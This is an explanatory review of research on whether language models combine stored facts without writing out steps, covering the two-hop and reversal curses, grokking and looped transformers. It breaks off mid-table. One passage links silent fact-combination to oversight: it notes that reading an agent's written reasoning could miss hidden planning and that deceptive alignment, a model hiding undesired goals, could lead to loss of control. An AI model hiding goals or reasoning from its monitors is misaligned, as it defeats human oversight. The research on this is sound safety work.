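Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, gave Llama 2 7B short texts with invented names. One text, for example, stated that a species belongs to a genus and that the genus belongs to a family. The model could usually name the species' family. When the researchers added a second, unrelated chain of the same form, the probability of the right answer fell by half. The model gave the two families about equal probability, which suggests that it selected the right kind of answer but didn't follow the link through the genus.

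To see how this could happen, they trained a three-layer transformer on an abstract version of the task. Each sequence contained five chains, such as A → B and B → C, followed by the first item of one chain. The model had to give that chain's last item, which for A was C.

For about the first 400 training steps, the network learned to guess among the five possible end items without chaining. It raised an item's score when the item came after an arrow and lowered it when the item came before one. A bridge such as B appears once in each position, so the two effects cancelled out. An end item such as C appears only after an arrow, so its score stayed raised.

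After about 800 steps, accuracy jumped abruptly to nearly 100%, and the mechanism had changed:

- In layer 1, each item after an arrow stores the item before it, so B stores A and C stores B.
- In layer 2, the question's item, A, finds the item that has stored A, which is B, and copies it.
- In layer 3, the network uses B in the same way to find C.

The network was then making two lookups, using the result of the first to start the second. Each extra hop would need another layer. To test whether this mechanism could explain the jump, Guo and colleagues built a mathematical model that left out the guessing trick and had three adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each layer's step. The model's error stayed flat for about 1,000 training steps, then dropped suddenly as all three numbers rose together. Each layer's step is of little use without the others, which may be why the ability appears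 so abruptly.

Llama 2 seemed to be stuck at the guessing stage until Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on just 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distracting chain. Afterwards it gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. A method that worked only for two chains would not have carried over to five, so the model had probably learned to follow the links. This is inferred from its answers, because Guo and colleagues traced the mechanism in detail only in the three-layer network.

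## The two-hop curse, or the failure to combine facts learned separately

Teaching a model to link two facts stored in its weights proved much harder than teaching Llama 2 to link facts in its prompt. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned language models on invented facts and found that the models learned the facts but couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step. They suggested that this might be a fundamental limit of language models. In 2025 they dropped that suggestion and renamed the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, after adding an experiment in which a model did combine separately learned facts.

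### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

The researchers used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. No web page states that Russ is married to Hay, or that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They also wrote the training examples themselves, so they knew which names appeared together. If a model learned the marriage and the birthplace from separate examples, it can name the birthplace of Russ's spouse only by combining the two facts or by a lucky guess. (The names are odd because each had to be a single token.)

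Balesni and colleagues made 693 such triplets, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. Every triplet had four question-and-answer pairs. One was about the marriage, and one was about the birthplace. The other two asked where the person's spouse was born, but one answer named the spouse before giving the city, while the other gave only the city.

For 450 of the triplets, training included all four pairs, so the models could practise two-hop questions and had some incentive to learn a general method. For the remaining 243, training included only the marriage and the birthplace, and the two-hop questions served as the test. Each pair appeared in 30 wordings, which helps a model learn the fact and not just one sentence. The number of training pairs was therefore

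450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 54,000 + 14,580 = 68,580

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts well and usually answered the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama got none right, even though the researchers restricted its choices to the 243 cities in the test. A random guess among those cities would be right about 0.4% of the time.

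A model can score zero despite partial learning, because training might make the right city more likely without making it the most likely answer. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could check for this by comparing the loss on the right city with the loss on a city chosen at random from the other test answers. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models showed almost no preference for the right city.

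Missing knowledge can't explain this failure, because the same weights produced the right city once the model had written "Hay". Practice on two-hop questions about 450 triplets did not carry over to the other 243. Llama stayed at chance on those, as it did when trained only on single facts.

### Two repairs that didn't work

One possible cause is the layer-order problem, which Biran and colleagues had seen signs of with real facts. The network may store Hay's birthplace in earlier layers than Russ's marriage, and so identify Hay too late to look up the birthplace.

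Balesni and colleagues point out that bad ordering alone should cause only about half the questions to fail. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the marriage would be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace half the time. Fewer questions should fail if the network stores some facts in more than one place. But if fine-tuning instead put all the new facts into the same few layers, the order could be wrong much more often.

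They therefore forced Llama to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces. They trained it on the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24, and then on the two-hop questions with all layers free to change. They went through these stages twice, because training on one kind of example tends to erase some of what the model learned from another. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but remained close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which makes the test less clean, but if the order of the facts had been the only problem, the model should have improved much more.

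The other repair trained the network directly to represent the bridge entity. The researchers added a term to the training objective:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. L_aux is low when the internal state at the end of "Russ's spouse" encodes Hay, and c sets its weight. They applied L_aux at layer 10 of Llama's 32 and tried two versions. One trained the state to produce "Hay" when read with the logit lens. The other trained it to resemble the vector that represents "Hay" at the network's input.

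On the practice questions, L_aux fell to zero, so the network learned to represent the right spouse. On the test questions it mostly failed to do so, and its answers stayed at chance. It had apparently memorised which spouse to represent for each practice question, without learning to look the spouse up. We therefore learn little from the experiment about whether the network could have used the spouse for another lookup if it had represented the right one. L_aux wouldn't have taught the network to do this, since it rewarded only representing the spouse.

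### When facts do combine

Llama did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." It could then answer some of the test questions without writing anything but the answer. It could also answer some with no fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

The success with shared documents may come from association. If "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, the model can learn that one tends to follow the other without using the marriage. In an online discussion of the paper, Balesni and colleagues agreed that this probably doesn't count as true reasoning.

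They had also tried placing facts about other couples between the two relevant facts in each document. With three other couples, accuracy was lower but still above chance. With ten, it fell to chance, although the loss was still better than for random answers. A reader who reran the version with three other couples got about 25% on one run, compared with about 5% in the paper, and took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. But each document names four cities, so a model that remembered the document and picked one of its cities at random would also score 25%. A better test would be whether the right city comes up more often than each of the other three.

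The strongest evidence comes from an experiment Balesni and colleagues added in 2025, which combined an invented fact with a natural one. They adapted the design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Llama learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of her favourite language. It had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document could have connected him with her.

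The researchers built 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts each and fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset. The models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought.

A model that always combined the facts it knew would have scored about 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%. The actual score was a little under a third of that. If none of the correct answers were guesses, the compositionality gap was about 69%. Scores also varied widely by kind of question.

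Guessing can't account for the whole 20%. Some answers are common enough to guess, but a model that relied on common answers would do equally well if the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions. The loss was much lower on the correct answers than on the shuffled ones. A name might occasionally hint at an answer, since Virtanen is a common surname in Finland and one of the paper's examples gives Finland as her country of birth, but her name doesn't hint at Scala.

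*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) got a similar 17% from Llama 3 8B on an 18-dataset version of this test, and raised it to 49% by changing how fine-tuning stores the new facts.

Balesni and colleagues always made the invented fact the first hop. Feng and colleagues had tested OLMo-7B with the new fact in either position. When the new fact was the first hop, "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the task was to name the language people speak in John Doe's city. When it was the second hop, "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the task was to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The model could use new facts in both positions, but it needed different layers for each.

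To show this, they froze some layers during fine-tuning, which forced the new facts into the remaining layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 means the model always ranked it first.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
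| All (no new facts learned) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly unless all the layers were frozen. But it could make little use of a fact as the first hop if the fact was stored only in the late layers, or as the second hop if it was stored only in the early and middle layers. The order of storage therefore matters when the other fact is natural. This makes the failure of the forced ordering more puzzling, because Balesni and colleagues had put the marriages and birthplaces in what should have been the right order.

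### A bridge that is only an output

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the network represents Hay differently when it is about to write the name than when it reads it. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay changes the weights so that the last layers give "Hay" a high score. Learning that Hay was born in Showing changes how the network responds to "Hay" in its input. When the model has to answer immediately, looking up Russ's spouse produces Hay in the output form, but the stored birthplace responds only to the input form. A chain of thought solves the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

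The hypothesis fits several of the results. If a prompt contains both facts, the model can read the name there. If a training document contains both, the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. Forcing the facts into the right layers wouldn't help, because the earlier layers' output would still not trigger recall of the birthplace.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found indirect support by measuring how much information transformers of different sizes can store. Learning to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought used about as much capacity as storing every fact twice, perhaps once for each hop. With a chain of thought, models needed to store each fact only once. The researchers trained probes on the network's internal states but found no evidence of duplicate copies. They also found that a model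 could combine two invented facts only if each had already appeared in the same position in some other two-hop question.

The mixed questions are harder to explain. The model learned "Scala" as an output, just as it did "Hay", yet it could sometimes answer who created Nadia's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues say they have no good explanation. One idea is that a bridge entity has to appear in many facts, both as the subject and as the answer, before the network forms a representation that works in either role. Scala appears throughout the pretraining data, whereas Hay appears in only two facts.

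An informal experiment by a reader of the paper gives this idea some support. The reader trained small models on sets of six linked items, such as a country, a colour and an animal. After training on 12 of the 30 possible links from one item to another, the models could fill in links they hadn't been trained on, and the items in each set formed clusters inside the network.

If this is right, a model's ability to combine facts depends on how richly it has learned about an entity, not on whether it did so in pretraining or fine-tuning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) is consistent with this, since it found that pretraining alone doesn't make facts easy to combine. It tested models on questions such as the birthday of a person's friend, using a population of 100,000 individuals. For people whose facts had never appeared in combination during pretraining,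 the models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but in most of the set-ups they very rarely combined the two.

### Why the authors withdrew their stronger conclusion

In the 2024 version, Balesni and colleagues also tested nine commercial and open models on real facts, counting only questions whose separate facts the model knew. Without a chain of thought, Llama 3.1 405B still got every question wrong in about half of the categories. The researchers took this as a sign that the curse extended to the strongest models of the time, and suspected that the successes came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining.

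If models had been generally unable to combine facts silently, that would have supported the hope that people can oversee AI agents by reading what the agents write. The 2024 paper also argued that this inability would make deceptive alignment, in which a model hides undesired goals behind good behaviour, less likely to lead to a loss of control, because pursuing a hidden goal might need the same silent reasoning.

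The result with Nadia and Scala ruled out a general inability to combine facts learned separately. Llama 3 8B failed completely when both facts were invented but succeeded when one was natural, so the failure must have depended on how it had learned the facts. Preliminary tests showed that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases didn't explain the difference. Balesni and colleagues now warn that tests like their original experiment can understate a model's ability to combine facts, while scores on real-world facts can overstate it. They recommend testing oversight more directly, by having AI agents attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

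A commenter replied that they were conceding too much, since basic experiments like theirs can still reveal how language models learn differently from people. The researchers partly agreed, saying that they might have overreacted to an unexpected result and that a score of 20% still meant two-hop reasoning was unreliable without writing out the steps.

The original finding still holds in a narrower form. Models of this kind fail to combine two facts without writing out their reasoning if they learned both by fine-tuning on separate documents and have not seen the bridge entity anywhere else. This limits what a model can do with newly taught facts. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge that appeared in many contexts during pretraining, which includes most of what a model would need for a harmful plan.

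### The reversal curse

Balesni and colleagues had expected to find something like the *reversal curse*, an earlier result by some of the same researchers. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A". For example, they taught GPT-3 that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", always giving her name before the description. They then asked the model who had directed the film.

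They used 30 such facts for each order, with 30 paraphrases of every fact. Another set appeared in both orders, so the model could have learned that such statements are reversible. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

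The right name was no more probable than a random one, much like the right city in the two-hop experiment. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help. But when the prompt stated the fact, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of reversal has to use the correct inverse relation. Sometimes the relation has to change as well as the order of the names, as when "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

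Berglund and colleagues used questions like this to test for the curse in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which orders the training data stated each fact, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

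The reversal curse is easy to understand if we picture a feed-forward block as a memory of keys and values. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" creates an entry whose key matches her name and whose value makes the film's title a more likely output, but it creates no entry whose key matches the film. The same picture supports part of the hypothesis about Hay, since learning a name as an output doesn't prepare the network to use it as an input. The two-hop failure is still different from the reversal curse, because the two-hop questions about Russ use both facts in the direction in which the model learned them. A model could therefore be free of the reversal curse and still fail those questions.

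Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversal tasks.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) still found the reversal curse in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Ordinary next-token training gave close to 0% accuracy on four reversal tests, although the training data showed many other facts in both directions. They also tested a method that puts a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so the model may see the film's title before it has to produce the director's name. With this method, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, reached 45% accuracy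 on the invented celebrities. Accuracy fell back to zero when the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question would ask for.

Even the successful models didn't seem to store each fact in one form that they could use in both directions. Their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the step between them from the step between two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated link between them. Johnston and colleagues similarly inferred from two-hop questions that a network seems to need a second copy of a fact to use it in a second way.

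Two other results show that the curse can be avoided. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a model with 1 billion weights from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks. They also proved that a single-layer transformer can overcome the curse when trained this way. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) instead changed the model's design so that it learns to predict internal representations of concepts. Their model could reverse facts without training on reversed text or reading sentences in both directions, and it did better with added memory layers that keep concepts separate.

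## Training and architectures that make separate facts combine

Changes to the training data or to a network's design can help a model combine facts, as well as reverse them. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers that researchers train from scratch only on facts about an invented world. The researchers therefore know exactly which facts the training data contains and which of them it presents in combination.

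### Generalising long after memorising

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, such as "the mother of a is b". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions, each combining two facts, with their answers. The questions used only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only on their own.

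New questions about the practised facts are *in-distribution*, meaning they resemble the training examples in the way that matters for the test, while questions about the unpractised facts are *out-of-distribution*.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had mostly memorised the answers. It got more than 99% of the training questions right, but its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation *grokking*. Out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

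Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. Memorising everything requires storing the 40,000 facts plus 273,600 answers, or about 314,000 items. Working out the answers requires at most 80,000, because each fact is stored at most twice, once in the lower layers for the first hop and once in the upper layers for the second. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less. Grokking came sooner when the researchers increased the penalty.

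If this explanation is right, the ratio of combined to single facts should matter more than the total amount of data, and in the experiments it did. The run above had 7.2 two-hop questions for each practised fact. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made little difference.

This also explains the out-of-distribution failure. The network stores a second copy of a fact in its upper layers only if some training question requires it there, and no training question required the unpractised facts there.

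Wang and colleagues got much better results with comparison. They taught another transformer facts such as people's ages and trained it to say which of two people was older. It again generalised only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with facts it hadn't practised comparing. A comparison doesn't need one lookup to finish before the other starts, so both lookups can use the same copy of the facts in the lower layers. Greenblatt found a similar contrast in commercial models, which could add two recalled numbers far more reliably than they could use the sum for another lookup.

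In a harder version, the training data left out some people's ages and included only a few comparisons between them and others. The transformer inferred most of the missing ages during training and answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, were given the facts in their prompts and scored at most 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Long training on a set of facts can thus produce conclusions that are not stated in the training data.

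### Which of the two facts causes the failure

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions joined two unpractised facts, so they couldn't show which hop caused the failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separated the hops by testing all four combinations of practised and unpractised facts, using the same kind of world and another eight-layer model.

Accuracy depended mainly on whether the model had practised the second fact. When it had, accuracy reached nearly 100% if it had also practised the first fact and more than 80% if it had not. When the model had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near zero, whether or not it had practised the first. For questions like the "Imagine" example, the model could use an unpractised fact about who performed a song, but not an unpractised fact about whom the performer married.

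To find out why an unpractised first fact could work, the researchers tested whether the network represents a bridge entity the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. By layer 5, the state at the position of the first relation represents the bridge. They replaced that state with the one the model forms when it processes a different fact with the same answer. For the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", this would be like replacing the state for "the performer of Imagine" with the state for "the father of Sean Lennon". If the model still outputs "Yoko Ono", the two states for Lennon are interchangeable.

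Early in training, such swaps usually spoiled the answer. Swaps using practised facts began to work at about the time the model started to answer new questions about those facts. Swaps using unpractised facts began to work later, as accuracy rose on questions with an unpractised first fact. Adding random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model depended on that state. The timing suggests that a consistent representation of the bridge lets the model continue from a fact it has never combined with another, but the representation and this ability could improve together without one causing the other.

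The second hop fails because training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to retrieve them. When the model completes "the spouse of John Lennon is", the lower layers retrieve Yoko Ono, and the upper layers only convert that result into an output token. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive Lennon instead and must retrieve his spouse.

Two checks support this account:

- For single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly. The upper layers were therefore doing little more than converting a finished answer. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions.
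- The researchers stopped the last position from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8, and the model could still answer most single-fact questions. When they cut off the bridge in the same layers, two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero.

If this diagnosis is right, teaching the upper layers to look up the unpractised facts should fix the failure. The researchers further trained layers 6 to 8 of the model on those facts, using the network's own internal states for an entity and a relation as input instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions about those facts, yet accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that had failed.

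This is stronger evidence than the two checks, because the repair targeted the layers identified as faulty. The repair would be awkward to apply to a large language model, since someone would have to collect suitable internal states for every fact. A second repair, making the upper and lower layers share weights, avoids that problem.

### Longer chains need more examples and more layers

Models need more training questions to learn longer chains of facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on a world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

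| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The amount of training data required grew tenfold with each hop, and four to five times in a smaller world with 10 relations. Yao and colleagues call this growth exponential, though they tested only three chain lengths and a coarse set of data sizes. Pretrained GPT-2 and versions with up to 770 million weights showed similar growth. As hops were added, the model needed to train on a smaller share of the possible questions, so it was not simply memorising them.

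The amount of training data needed seems to depend on the number of possible combinations of relations, not the number of facts in the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples instead of 2 million.

The order of training also matters. A model trained on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop, needed only 100,000 four-hop examples. Mixing the two-hop and three-hop questions in from the start helped much less. Tests during training suggest that the gradual approach lets the network build each lookup on the previous one, whereas a model that starts with four-hop questions has to develop several at once.

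Inside the trained four-hop model, patching showed the lookups happening in order, with the first bridge mattering most in layer 1 and later ones in deeper layers. Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the length of the network's vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer. The number of functions that a chain of k relations can compute may grow exponentially with k, so identifying the right one can take at least k/2 bits. Attention can bring at most 4LpdH bits about the relations to the end of the question, so the network needs 4LpdH ≥ k/2, which gives the formula. The proof assumes that where the network attends doesn't depend on the person in the question, and it covers the worst case, since some sets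 of relations allow shortcuts.

For a model of this size with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula gives a minimum of one layer for chains of up to about 1.2 million hops. In practice, shallower models trained in the smaller world needed three layers to reach 90% accuracy on two hops, four layers on three hops and five layers on four hops.

### Returning the bridge to the layers that store the facts

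Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, use the same layers more than once for each token. If f is the whole stack of layers and h the internal state, each pass computes

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ)

If the network identifies Lennon only after the layers that store his marriage have run, the next pass sends that result through those layers again. Biran and colleagues did this by hand with back-patching. One copy of each fact is then enough for both hops, so the second hop can use a fact that appeared only on its own in training.

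Wang and colleagues tried a version of this in 2024 by giving the top four layers of their model the same weights as the bottom four. It began to answer out-of-distribution questions, though much later than in-distribution ones. The same change is the second remedy in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, with these results:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
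| Practised | Practised | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 84% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for the looped model, about 80% in the second row and 60% in the last, both still far above zero. On natural-language questions about real entities, looped models scored 62% to 66% when both facts were unpractised.

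A looped model also does more computation than one that uses its layers once, so extra depth might explain the improvement. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing a model that used four layers twice with one that had eight separate layers, so that both did the same amount of computation. Only the looped model learned to combine unpractised facts. It first memorised the training questions, then generalised to new questions about practised facts, and much later to questions about unpractised ones.

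Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer chains, of up to 12 hops, and then allowed more passes at test time than in training. A model trained with six passes could handle chains of up to 14 hops, and one trained with eight passes up to 19. But too many passes made the answers worse. The model's preference for the right answer peaked and then declined, which researchers call *overthinking*.

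In another run, which varied the number of passes during training, a looped model learned chains of up to 22 hops from 15,000 questions of each length. It needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four hops but very few more to reach 19. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the data needed grew steeply with the number of hops. Their best training order reduced that growth, and the two studies used different invented worlds, so looping may not explain the whole difference. Still, a network that reuses one lookup procedure has less to learn for each extra hop than one that needs a new set of layers each time.

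Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) showed in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* that these models use the bridge entities. In Kohli and colleagues' models, the bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. Massoli and colleagues then changed the part of the internal state that represented one bridge in a ten-hop chain. The later bridges changed to match within one further pass, and so did the final answer. When they instead substituted a state that represented the same entity but was reached through a different relation, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases.

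They also found that recalling a single fact can take up many of the available passes. In separate models with four passes, facts about 20,000 people became almost fully readable about halfway through, but facts about 100,000 people took nearly all four passes. A model storing that many facts might have few passes left for a second hop. Rewarding the right answer after every pass, not just the last, removed the delay.

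### When looping is not enough

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with two separate groups of 500 entities. They trained a looped transformer on the single facts about both groups, but on two-hop questions about only the first. The model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group and only 8.3% about the second.

The first pass worked even for the second group. After it, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost exactly 1. But the vector that encoded the bridge pointed in a rather different direction from the network's *embedding* of that entity, the vector it uses when the name appears in text. Their cosine similarity was 0.27, where 1 would mean the same direction. The layers had learned to look up facts about an entity from its embedding, but on the second pass they received this other vector instead.

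Fu and colleagues corrected the vector between the two passes, without any retraining:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αe

Here h is the state that encodes the bridge, e is the embedding of the entity that h most strongly predicts, and α sets how much of e to mix in. Accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1 and approached 100% with α at about 0.5. The network had both facts and a working lookup procedure, and it failed only because the bridge was in the wrong form.

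Balesni and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation for why their models couldn't use Hay. They suggested that the network had learned the name as an output but not in the form it uses for reading. Their models weren't looped, so the result doesn't prove that this explanation applies to them, but it shows that such a mismatch can cause nearly total failure. Fu and colleagues built the correction into a new design, DiscoLoop, which reached near-perfect accuracy in their tests.

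Later results were less encouraging. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a similar two-group world but wrote the facts as short sentences. An ordinary looped transformer, an eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop all scored 1.2% or less on the second group. The looped model may have failed partly because it had only two to four two-hop examples per fact, compared with about seven for Kohli and colleagues' model and 12.6 for Wang and colleagues'. Zhang and Chen trace DiscoLoop's failure to a shortcut in which the second pass copies an answer that the first pass already found. Training on single facts then no longer trains the lookup that the second hop needs.

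They designed a looped model, Baton, that passes the bridge on as an embedding and prevents this copying. The version that best suited their purposes ended at 96% to 100% accuracy on the second group when training rewarded only the final answer, as in most of the experiments on looping. When they instead trained Baton to predict every token, as language models learn to do, its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49% by the end of training.

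During the decline, Baton still answered all the single-fact questions about the second group and usually still found the bridge, but it lost the ability to carry out the second hop. In one variant of the experiment, the decline disappeared when training stopped rewarding predictions of the other words in two-hop sentences, but Zhang and Chen don't know how those predictions cause the decline. If something similar happens in large models, a good looped design won't be enough by itself, because ordinary training could make a model gradually lose an ability it had already acquired.

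There is still little evidence from looped models trained on ordinary text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which describes a family of such models called Ouro, reports that looped models learned a three-hop task about invented people from fewer examples than an unlooped model with the same number of weights. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines two Ouro models that pass each token through their layers four times. After one pass, both models could answer nearly all one-hop questions, but the smaller model failed 42% of two-hop questions and the larger failed 35%. Transferring attention queries between passes corrected some failures, but on natural questions the benefit shrank in the larger model and disappeared in the smaller one. The study's prompts stated the facts, so it doesn't test whether looping helps these models combine facts stored in their weights.

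### What might explain GPT-6 Astra's gain

GPT-6 Astra is far better than earlier models at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. Two days before its release, the news outlet The Information reported that it uses recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks this is highly likely, but he noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not confirmed it and that outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights.

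Subramani suspects looping because it would give the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, as in the small experiments. It would also let each pass send its whole internal state to the next pass. That state can carry much more information than the single token added at each step of a written chain of thought.

According to Subramani, OpenAI says Astra can do the extra lookups simply because it is a more intelligent model, not because of recurrence or training against written reasoning. Subramani objects that this isn't really an explanation, because some specific mechanism must allow those lookups.

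Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how many sequential steps Astra can carry out in a forward pass and rules out looping dozens of times through a stack as deep as GPT-4's. But it doesn't establish whether Astra loops. If GPT-4 hypothetically had 100 layers, a model with 200 separate layers and a model that used 100 layers twice would both fit the statement.

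Those two designs could differ greatly in how well they combine facts. Kohli and colleagues' two models also had the same depth, and only the looped one could combine unpractised facts. Subramani's hypothesis is therefore compatible with Pachocki's statement. A second pass might help more by making facts available again than by adding steps.

Some mechanisms would also fit OpenAI's account. Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer learned to combine facts by storing second copies of them in its upper layers, and it did so faster when training contained more combined examples. A larger model with better training data could store second copies of far more facts. Subramani's questions used real facts about rivers, airports and chemical elements, and many of these facts have probably appeared in some combination in the training text. Scores on latent two-hop questions had also risen severalfold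 between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so large gains are possible without looping if those models aren't looped.

Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data, and thinks The Information overestimated what looping contributes. He cites a study in which looped models needed roughly 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. That advantage is modest, but it is an average over ordinary text. Multi-hop questions are a tiny part of such text, so looping could help a great deal with them and barely change the average.

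The public evidence can't settle the matter, but OpenAI could by training two models that differ only in looping and comparing them on multi-hop questions. A weaker test would be to repeat Balesni and colleagues' experiment on Astra, fine-tuning it on pairs of invented facts split across separate documents. Success would be evidence for looping, since GPT-4o and the other models they tested scored no better than chance, but failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because looped models can fail at this too.

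## Whether recall and reasoning use different parts of the network

Although reasoning about stored facts depends on recalling them, the parts of a network that store facts could be separate from the parts that combine them. If they are, researchers should be able to damage or strengthen one ability without affecting the other. A developer could then stop a model from reciting its training text without making it worse at logic, or make it work out an answer it would otherwise recall.

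To show convincingly that recall and reasoning use different parts of the network, researchers need to find one change that harms recall but not reasoning, and another that does the reverse. If they find only the first, the two abilities might still share the same parts, with recall being easier to disrupt.

### Switching parts off

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report both results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They used 30 recall questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They found the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded more to one kind of question, then switched them off.

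| Parts switched off | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
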